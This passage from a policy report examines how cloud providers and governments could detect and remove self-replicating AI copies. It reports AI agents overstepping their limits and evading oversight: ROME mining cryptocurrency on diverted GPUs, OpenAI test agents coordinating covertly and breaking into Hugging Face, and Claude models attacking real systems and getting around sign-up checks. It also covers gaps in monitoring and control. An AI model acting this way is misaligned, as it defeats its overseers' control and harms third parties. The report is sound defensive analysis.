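None of these studies tests the whole process, from opening a real account to running a copy on the rented machine. RepliBench simulates the sign-up, and the other tests start after it or avoid it. As a result, no one has measured how often an AI can pass a commercial provider's identity check, pay the first bill and install itself. The tests also didn't require a copy to earn the money to rent its machine.

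The tests provide even less evidence about how long copies could survive attempts to remove them. The longest runs, in the worm study, lasted seven days, and nobody was trying to remove the worm. In Liu and colleagues' test, a simple automated program removed copies but did not search for them elsewhere. No test has shown whether a family of copies could last for weeks against a provider that investigates accounts, closes them and warns other companies. No model company in these tests tried to recognise API-dependent copies and cut them all off.

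A provider could run such a test itself by placing harmless copies in ordinary-looking accounts, with a hidden limit on how far they can spread, and not telling the staff who handle abuse. It could then record how many copies the staff found, how many innocent customers they suspended and how long each copy lasted. The average life of a copy would be the most useful result, because the growth calculation depends on it and everyone has so far had to guess it.

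## Incidents on real cloud systems and who noticed them

Compute providers have little experience removing AI copies, but they have long dealt with machines doing work that the account's owner never approved. The oldest example is cryptocurrency mining on stolen accounts, and AI agents have recently caused other incidents. These cases give some idea of how long an unwanted program runs before anyone notices it.

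### Mining on stolen accounts

Cryptocurrency mining means running calculations to earn newly issued coins. It takes a lot of hardware and electricity, so thieves like to do it at someone else's expense. A thief who gets a cloud customer's access key starts as many powerful machines as the account allows and keeps the coins. The provider may notice traffic to a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work. Otherwise, the customer may learn of the theft only from the bill.

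An AI could use a stolen account in much the same way, but its copies would probably be harder to notice than miners. Mining traffic goes to recognisable places, while a copy's traffic, if it has any, can look ordinary. Miners also have a reason to keep adding machines, since each one earns them more, while a copy can stay on one GPU. At $2 an hour, that GPU adds about $1,460 a month to the bill. A small business would spot this at once, but a company that spends $500,000 a month on computing might not.

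InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* contrasts cryptocurrency mining with a newer use of stolen keys. A miner has to start machines, avoid detection and turn computing into money over several days. A thief whose stolen key gives access to hosted AI models can resell that access immediately, without running any machines. An AI copy that depends on a hosted model's API needs the same access, so thefts of model access may be a better guide to such copies than mining is.

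### The ROME agent

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent for programming tasks, on Alibaba's cloud. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the first warning of a problem came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, not from the training records. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

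The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the developers compared the times of the alerts with their own logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining and, in one case, opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine, though none of its tasks had called for either.

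A cloud provider's security product raised the first alarm, but this was a favourable case because such products are designed to detect mining and probing. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second language model, the outside connection might have been the only activity the firewall could flag. The alerts also could not show that an AI was responsible. The developers needed their training logs to establish that, and an ordinary provider would not have those logs.

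The developers don't say how long the mining lasted, what it cost or when it stopped. They report responding by training the agent on examples of safe behaviour. Some later accounts add details of doubtful origin. SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, an opinion column, dates the alerts to 3–7 March 2026 and describes the agent authorising payments from corporate digital wallets. The developers mention no such payments, and the dates are hard to reconcile with a paper from December 2025.

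### Agents and the cloud bill

In May 2026, an operator gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. According to InfoQ, the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, added other services, then repeatedly ran its set-up instructions, which duplicated all of it. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

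In a similar case, thieves took an access key from a three-person agency's server and used $14,000 worth of Claude models in one day through Amazon's service for hosted AI. The agency normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. It had planned to use only a small, cheap model, but its key worked for all the models because Amazon had removed a setting that kept them off until a customer requested them.

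At $2 per GPU-hour, $14,000 would rent about 290 GPUs for a day, but a small account's GPU quota would normally prevent that. The agency had no comparable limit on hosted models, so copies that called those models through the API with the same key could have multiplied much faster than copies that needed GPUs.

Both customers learned of the problem from the charge to their card. Amazon's billing data, which its budget alerts also use, can be up to 24 hours late. Its activity log, however, records within minutes that someone has started a machine or sent a request to a model. Amazon therefore had early evidence in both cases, but neither customer had an alert that used it.

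This delay weakens the spending caps discussed earlier. Suppose a provider enforces a $500 monthly cap using data that is 24 hours old, and each GPU costs $2 an hour. One GPU can overspend by only $48. A hundred GPUs reach the cap after two and a half hours and can then spend another $4,800 before the provider stops them. A cap is good enough against a copy that stays small, but a quota works better against fast copying because it takes effect before the machines start.

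Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, recommends blocking expensive machine types and setting alerts for when large machines start. Customers can already do both. A provider enforcing a replication ban could make these settings the default for new accounts to also protect customers who had never thought about the risk.

### Cloud jobs inside AI companies

An extra agent is harder to notice on an AI company's own systems. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

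In early 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the risk of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal one. METR did not report finding one.

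Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, describes a study in which David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was a hostile Claude model. Agents there could often use the same tools as the employees they worked for, including tools that start long-running cloud jobs. The monitoring of AI agents did not cover some of those jobs, and an agent could have used this gap to get enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

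An agent would have had to get the weights separately. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to them, though Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta. Without the weights, an agent could still have used the extra computing power to run more agents that called the company's existing models.

Rein thought that Anthropic would catch a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most, because the agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything. Cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring could each reveal it. METR also found that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling 16 good plans for evading the monitoring from 16 bad ones.

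The difference between days and weeks matters because, in the earlier growth example, a population of copies dies out if they last three days on average and grows if they last two weeks. Rein's estimate is one expert's judgement about the models of early 2026. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he found, while its models have been improving.

An outside company that hosted the cluster would have little chance of noticing the extra job, for the reasons given earlier.

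### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, many of them impossible to solve as intended. Around 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

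OpenAI had a warning sign before the attack began. On 4 July, agents used an internal software store so heavily that it broke down. Security staff started investigating the next day and learned that agents had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI paused several tests and replaced the store, which erased the messages that agents had left there. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were exchanging messages through the new store.

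The agents got into Hugging Face early on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. The company then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Two days is quick compared with the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for detecting intrusions.

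But most of the attack had ended a day earlier. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, rather than that they ran out of budget. The investigation describes no agent copying its own weights, and the models ran on OpenAI's systems throughout. The agents therefore depended on OpenAI, just as API-dependent copies depend on a model company, and the attack faded when their runs ended.

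The attack also involved a compute provider, Modal. On 9 July, agents gained control of a sandbox that one of Modal's customers was running, and they later used it as a base for the attack. Modal therefore had a real customer on file. Wijk and colleagues describe no alarm at Modal until four days later, on 13 July, when Hugging Face, the victim, contacted it to have the agents locked out. They were not investigating Modal, so it may have noticed something earlier.

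Establishing whose agents they were took longer. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind it. The two companies named OpenAI's models on 21 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse its logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A provider that has to investigate AI copies quickly may need to set up a similar model in advance.

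### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic did not notice a set of break-ins by its own models until it searched its old records. An outside partner had built hacking exercises for Claude and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. IST dates the earliest to April, roughly three months before the disclosure.

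The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

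The four incidents involved seven test runs, so the first stage flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for every run involved in an incident. Anthropic could review that many because it had the full transcripts and a model to read them. A compute provider would not have the transcripts, so it could not carry out the second stage this way.

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to catch it. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on these cases, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying incident. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated that as true.

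### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research machines. It can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model. Once a job is marked for stopping, the system refuses its next request. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests.

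The 35 seconds begin only when a person or automated monitor decides to stop the job. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear an alert within OpenAI's 30-minute target. Nearly all of the planned delay is therefore time spent noticing and judging the problem. The response would still be far faster than in July, when agents exchanged messages for days.

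The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research jobs. OpenAI has separate shutdown arrangements for the models it offers to customers. A copy running from stolen weights on someone else's machine wouldn't need Control Room's permission to run, so OpenAI couldn't stop it this way.

### Which controls would have worked

An outside provider's identity check at sign-up probably wouldn't have stopped any of these cases, because each involved a genuine customer, a victim's account or a company's own systems. Monitoring would have done better, as the table shows.

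| Case | Who held the account or system | Who or what noticed first | Time to notice | Could an outside provider's monitoring have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining with a stolen key | The victim | The provider or the victim | Varies | Yes, from mining traffic |
| ROME | Developers linked to Alibaba | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not reported | Yes, and it did |
| Scan of DN42 | The agent's operator | The operator, from a card charge | About a day | Yes, from the machines started |
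| Stolen access to Claude | The agency | The agency, from a card charge | About a day | Yes, from the jump in model use |
| METR's exercise at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody (hypothetical) | Days or weeks (estimate) | Probably not |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI and a Modal customer | Hugging Face's alert system | About two days after entry | Perhaps, at Modal |
| Claude's test incidents | Anthropic's testing partner | Anthropic's later searches | Up to about seven months | Yes, if the provider knew the machines should be offline |

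Simple sign-up checks hindered the agents in two of the cases. Hugging Face rejected some attempts to open accounts as bot activity because they came from an OpenAI server. Agents then used working credentials that one of them had found exposed on the internet. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model needed an account on a software-sharing site, which required an email address, and the email service required a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a phone number, but then found a free email service with fewer requirements.

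These checks were much weaker than an inspection of identity documents, and two examples can't show how a stronger check would perform. But the examples suggest that an agent facing a check at one company will look for a stolen account or a less careful company. This supports the earlier argument for covering more providers before making the checks at any one of them very strict.

A verified identity can still help after something goes wrong. Amazon could charge and negotiate with the customer behind the DN42 scan, and Modal could presumably contact its customer. Hugging Face had no customer record for its attackers and took days to learn who they belonged to.

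People can notice a problem and still misjudge it. ROME's developers first looked for an outside intruder, and OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the outage. A provider's abuse team could similarly mistake a copied AI for an ordinary stolen account and close that account without looking for others.

### The cases nobody noticed

All the known incidents were discovered either because a company reviewed its records or because they caused an obvious disturbance, such as an outage, mining traffic or a charge a thousand times a customer's usual monthly bill. A copy that rents one GPU and pays on time causes no such disturbance. Suppose that disruptive and quiet cases are equally common, and that people notice 90% of the disruptive ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Nine out of ten known cases would then be disruptive, and anyone who studied only the known cases would think detection works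 much better than it does.

The victims may be unrepresentative too. IST points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and that similar intrusions elsewhere could have done more damage. A victim with weaker defences might never have noticed the intrusion. The known cases also come disproportionately from companies that search their records and publish what they find. IST's August analysis covered only incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, while *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* described this year's incidents as involving all the leading AI companies.

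Anthropic's wider search gives some reassurance about the company's own tests and training, but it can't show what customers' agents do. A similar search of customers' requests might find copies that still depend on the API, but not copies that carry the model's weights with them.

A compute provider could instead check accounts at random, including those that look normal, and ask each owner to confirm every machine. If it checked 1,000 of a million accounts and found no copies, there could still be up to about 3,000 copies among the rest, at 95% confidence. It would have to check about 260,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten copies in the earlier example.

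## Laws and exercises on acting across borders

A provider that finds a copied AI can close the account it runs in, but the next copy may be in another country. The four machines in the Palisade experiment were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and no single government could have ordered all of them shut down.

Since 2021 the US government has tried to learn, and partly to control, who rents computing power from American companies or on American chips. It was concerned about foreign hackers and China's access to advanced chips. Parts of its rules would also suit a replication ban, but they don't give one country a quick way to have a machine in another country switched off.

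### The US proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Hackers linked to Russia had recently entered US and allied government networks in the SolarWinds break-in, partly through cloud services. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), industry opposition stalled the rules early in the Biden administration. Officials later revived them with the new aim of learning who was training powerful AI models.

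The department published its proposal in January 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. A US provider would have to establish whether each new customer and its beneficial owners are American. If they all were, the provider would have no further duties. The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment (including any cryptocurrency wallet) and the IP addresses it logs in from. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account and re-check the information periodically.

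The proposal sets no minimum size for these checks and includes free trials and small virtual servers, so it would cover the cheap web server of an API-dependent copy as well as a rented GPU. It is much broader than the researchers' designs, which have very high thresholds. The AI reporting duty is narrower. A provider would have 15 days to report a deal that could result in a foreign customer training a large model useful for hacking, but would not have to report a customer starting a finished model.

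Foreign resellers, which rent machines from a US provider and rent them on to others, would have to run the same checks, and the US provider would be responsible for their compliance. If the provider knew a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Civil fines could reach $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

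The Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures", which forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. But providers would not have to comply until 180 days after the decision. In the earlier growth example, the number of copies grows if they last more than 7.2 days on average, and 180 days is 25 times that. The Secretary would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the person or country was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. A copy that paid for its server and attacked nobody would not provide those grounds, even if no human had approved it.

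Providers could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and respond to signs of abuse. That may be a sensible trade-off for hacking but would be a poor one for replication, because an AI copy that runs quietly shows few such signs.

### Industry's objections and the rule's status

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover blogging sites and online storage. It also argued that a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everyone, so a rule about foreigners would affect every American customer too.

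For a replication ban, the second argument is a stronger objection to the exemption for Americans than to identity checks. An AI copy could claim to be an American customer, and an American's unapproved copy is as much of a problem as a foreigner's. A replication rule would work better if providers openly checked every customer.

The coalition's strongest evidence was a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. The committee concluded that checking foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors and might cause friction with allies. But it was judging the checks as a defense against hackers, and they should hinder a self-replicating AI more, for the reason given earlier.

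The coalition also doubted that the department had the legal power to do this. Both presidential orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law about threats from abroad, which the coalition thought might not cover dealings entirely among Americans. This objection would be more serious for a replication ban. An American's agent could copy itself to an American server with nothing foreign involved, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

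The department had hoped to issue final rules by the end of 2024. By March 2025, President Trump had revoked the Biden order on AI that was one of the proposal's two foundations, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rules as proposed. Cloud providers still had "no binding obligation to verify their customers" in spring 2026, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Microsoft plans to renew its call for a mandate in December, which suggests that this has not changed.

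### Chips rented in another country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy an advanced chip could therefore still rent one through the cloud.

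Many Chinese companies have rented chips in data centres abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Another Chinese company, Tencent, agreed to rent 15,000 chips from a cloud company in Japan for $1.2 billion. Both companies wanted the chips for business, not to hide AI copies, but an AI copy could rent one of those chips from abroad as easily as INF Tech rented 2,300, and the US authorities would have no customer record for it.

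The Remote Access Security Act would make remote access to controlled chips count as an export. BIS could then require licences for it and punish companies that broke the rules, whether their machines were abroad or in the United States. Providers would have to check that their customers, and the people using the machines, were unrestricted or had a licence. The act would give BIS this power, but BIS would still have to write the rules.

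The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which was before the Senate in spring 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A similar permission would help enforce a ban on self-replication, since a provider that finds an AI copy may hesitate to share a customer's details without clear legal protection. But under a voluntary system, the providers that monitor least carefully would have the least to report.

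### The rule of November 2026

BIS did not wait for Congress. Its interim final rule, published as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its purpose, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing chip controls. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

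The US rule on remote GPU access requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites that function as a single system. The rule also applies when a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones.

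The limit is the one mentioned earlier, about 760 H100s, so an arrangement like INF Tech's, with 2,300 faster chips, now exceeds it. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

No single copy would reach the limit, but the rule could still help indirectly. It appears to add up the computing that a site supplies to all companies from the listed countries. If so, an operator abroad that is close to the limit has to know which of its small customers have Chinese owners, so it has a reason to ask who they are. Under the researchers' high thresholds, it had no such reason. But the operator would be asking about nationality, so an unattended copy started by an Indonesian or a Brazilian would pass.

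The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The abolished parts include an export category for the weights of certain AI models. Under the old rule, an agent that sent such weights to a server abroad might have broken export law.

### The case against extending US rules abroad

Tan gives several reasons for caution. The US can surprise China with a cloud restriction only once, so using it early would waste it. China might retaliate, as it did with rare-earth exports in 2025 when the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Foreign data centres that find American rules too burdensome may switch to Chinese chips. Host countries would lose business and resent American authority over data centres on their soil.

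The worry about wasting a surprise doesn't apply to replication, because nobody is trying to surprise a rival, but the other objections do. If American chips come with checks, a provider can avoid the checks by buying other chips, so American pressure would gradually reduce the share of the world's computing that it affects.

The dispute over subsidiaries also shows how quickly such rules can be withdrawn. In *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Miller & Chevalier recounts that BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it less than two months later, during trade talks with China. If a government can trade away a control within weeks, other governments would know not to depend on it in a system for taking down AI copies.

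### Three levers on a foreign provider

Suppose an unapproved copy is running at a small GPU rental company in Malaysia, and the company ignores an email from the American provider that discovered it. Someone who wants to stop the copy can pressure the company in three ways.

The US government could threaten a foreign company's supply of chips. US export law can apply even to goods made abroad. Miller & Chevalier describe a June 2026 case in which BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei without US licences. The subsidiaries had made the products in Germany, but with American equipment and components. BIS attributed the violations partly to Bosch's failure to cope with a rule that dated from 2020, so enforcement was slow. A threat to future supplies would also have little effect on a company that is content with the GPUs it has,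 and BIS would need staff to pursue many small companies. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year and has asked for $215 million more for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team.

If the Malaysian company is reselling machines that belong to an American cloud company, the American company could switch them off. This is the fastest of the three options, and it doesn't need a new law, because a provider can write identity checks and takedown duties into its reseller contracts today. But if a company owns its hardware, no US provider has a contract to enforce against it. Long chains of resellers are also a problem, because the American company may know only the first reseller and might have to cut off hundreds of innocent customers to reach one copy.

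The Malaysian authorities could order the company to act. They have by far the clearest right to do so, and the order would work whatever chips the company uses. This approach fails if Malaysian law gives no official that power, or if the authorities don't believe the American evidence or have other priorities. Requests for legal help between countries usually pass through several offices on each side. To account for this weakness, the 2024 proposal would have had the Secretary consider whether the US had a legal-assistance treaty with a country and how well it had worked.

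A provider that owns Chinese chips in a country that won't cooperate is out of reach of all three.

### Europe and the foreign kill switch

Even friendly governments object when another country orders a takedown. When the European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package in June 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) traces this concern to the case of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the US imposed sanctions on him.

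In a larger case in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models because of a reported security flaw. Anthropic could only comply by disabling the models for everyone. The department later reversed the order. The shutdown would have stopped every API-dependent copy that relied on those models, in any country, but it also cut off all legitimate customers.

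The Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort services into four levels by how free they are of foreign control and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. American companies are adapting. Amazon has set up a European cloud operated by EU residents, and Microsoft has promised to challenge orders that would suspend its European operations. Chavez thinks these measures can't block a lawful US order but can slow one down. The delay would be welcome if the order were political, but it would be harmful if the order were meant to stop an AI that was copying itself.

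Some European resistance is older than these cases. Allison and Triolo mention a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plan for reporting on cloud customers could "reinforce American dominance". They worried about trade secrets, privacy and dependence on American companies. A Commission official could share all of these worries and still want a rogue copy in Frankfurt stopped within the hour. So the resistance is mainly about who gives the order, and a European authority that could give it quickly would address most of the objections.

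Chavez proposes that Washington bind itself to use its power over allies only for listed reasons. It would first give notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster process for real emergencies, and services such as health care would keep running throughout. A takedown system could borrow most of this, but prior notice is a problem because a capable AI copy with access to its owner's email would read the warning too.

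### What a replication treaty would have to add

The American rules are about who a customer is and how much computing they use. A treaty on replication would have to depend on whether a person approved the copy, and countries would first need to agree on whose approval counts. If Alice lives in Canada and her agent copies itself to a server in Finland, she may have given a standing permission that satisfies Canadian law but not Finnish law. Unless each country accepts approvals given under the other's rules, the copy could be legal in Canada and illegal in Finland.

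Countries would also need matching identity standards. If even one country accepts a blurred photograph of a document, a copy can open an account there and rent machines for use anywhere. The 2024 proposal let each provider choose its own methods, with or without documents, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. That flexibility is reasonable within one country with one regulator, but across countries it would let the laxest regulator set the standard for everyone.

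The treaty would need a takedown procedure. A request could identify the machine, give the evidence that an unapproved copy is running on it, and ask the provider to suspend the machine but keep its disk. Suspending is better than deleting because the owner may be innocent, and investigators will want to see where else the copy went. Some governments would be tempted to misuse the procedure by claiming that a dissident's server is running a rogue AI. An authority in the provider's country could review each request to protect against this, but the review would take time.

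Of all the provisions in the existing rules, the time periods are furthest from what responding to replication requires. The table lists those from the 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule.

| Step | Time allowed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Give the government a reseller's identity-check procedures on request | 10 days | 2024 proposal |
| Report a foreign customer's large training run | 15 days | 2024 proposal |
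| End the relationship with a reseller that hasn't fixed its problems | 30 days | 2024 proposal |
| Get a licence for existing services to Chinese customers | 90 days | November 2026 rule |
| Start obeying a special measure | 180 days | 2024 proposal |

All of these are longer than 7.2 days. They are normal for paperwork, and the officials who chose them had no reason to think about something that doubles every five days. Even a treaty with much shorter deadlines could miss the target. Suppose a provider in one country takes a day to discover that a copy has spread abroad, its government takes two days to send a request, the other government takes two days to approve it, and the foreign provider gives the account's owner three days to reply. The copy would last eight days. If the foreign provider suspends the machine before contacting the owner, the total falls to five.

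### Non-members and the example of banking

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, since criminals also look for the country with the weakest checks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes common standards for checking customers and finding the real owners of companies. It can't give orders to banks, but its members examine one another's laws and publicly list countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. The standards also say that when the UN Security Council lists someone for financing terrorism, countries should freeze that person's assets "without delay", ideally within hours.

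Countries can agree on common identity checks and very fast action without a world regulator, but the pressure to comply works because banks need each other. Chavez describes how in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The Treasury never finalised the measure, but the day after the proposal MBaer gave up its legal fight to keep its Swiss licence and went into liquidation.

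A data centre is much less exposed. If it loses access to new American chips, it can keep renting out its old ones for years, as long as it has electricity and an internet connection. Members of a replication treaty could refuse to resell computing to companies in non-member countries, or check customers from those countries more strictly. They could also copy the November 2026 rule, which lets the US impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. These measures would hurt a small country with a large rental industry but do little to China, which has its own chips and cloud companies.

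Allison and Triolo expected China to be more willing to join a multilateral system than an American one, though they thought either would be hard to achieve. In the system they sketched for training runs, companies report to their own governments, which share selected information with each other. The same arrangement could work for takedowns. The Chinese authorities would receive a request that they could check and carry out themselves, and no foreign official would give orders to a Chinese provider. But any government could ignore a request by disputing the evidence, and the others could hardly prove it wrong without access to the machine.

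### Who may order a takedown

Most takedowns don't need to involve an official, because a provider can suspend an account under its own terms of service. An official order matters when a provider refuses or when several providers have to act together.

The closest US powers are sanctions and export controls. Sanctions let the Treasury block a particular person or organisation, which is useful if a copy has a known owner. An abandoned copy is neither, so it is unclear whom the Treasury would name. Export controls are more flexible because they can apply to a type of use, and BIS could perhaps define running unapproved copies as one. But export controls still wouldn't cover an American copy running on a machine in the US.

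A government may also have the power to act but not know when to use it. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. They therefore considered it very important to find out quickly who was responsible.

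An exercise like this shows what people worry about when they read a scenario, but it doesn't show what a government would do. This scenario began with AI agents already so widespread that participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Still, their difficulty matches that of the real break-in at Hugging Face, when it took days to establish whose agents were responsible, even though both companies were American and willing to talk.

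Attribution matters less for a takedown than for retaliation, because a provider can suspend a machine that is attacking others without knowing whether a spy, a criminal or nobody is behind it. Attribution is harder to set aside when the machine is in another country. If American officials suspect that China launched the copies, they may not want to send the Chinese authorities a list of the machines they have identified. A treaty could help by making suspension routine and by stating that a request is not an accusation.

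An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found "no clear thresholds" for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate, and governments had no shared definition of what they were looking for. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition, consider requiring AI companies to report incidents, and share information, including about who uses large amounts of computing. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

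A replication ban would set one clear threshold, since any copy running without approval breaks it. But that threshold is much too low to trigger an emergency, because Alice's forgotten second server would meet it.

To match the response to the danger, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents into three classes by how much damage from the response would be justified. Class 0 incidents require disrupting no more than a single data centre. Class 1 allows authorities to shut down whole cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 means turning off critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people and requires the highest political approval.

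He also separates accidents from incidents in which an AI works against human control. He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. He recommends escalation against a hostile AI, in which increasingly senior officials approve each step and keep it in force until they are sure the danger is over.

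A provider often can't tell whether an unattended copy is a forgotten experiment or an AI avoiding its owner, because the two look the same from outside. At the lowest level this hardly matters, because suspending one account is mild and reversible. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers could go into use now with little political difficulty. Automatic suspension of a suspect account would be an obvious example, provided that false alarms are rare enough.

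The framework fits spreading copies less well. Gruetzemacher expects incidents to jump from one data centre to a great many, with little in between. The Palisade chain is a counterexample, since it involved only four machines but spanned four countries. It belongs in Class 0 by its cost, yet stopping it would have required cooperation between governments that he lists only for much more serious cases. He leaves international politics out of the framework and says only that a global response would need either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty.

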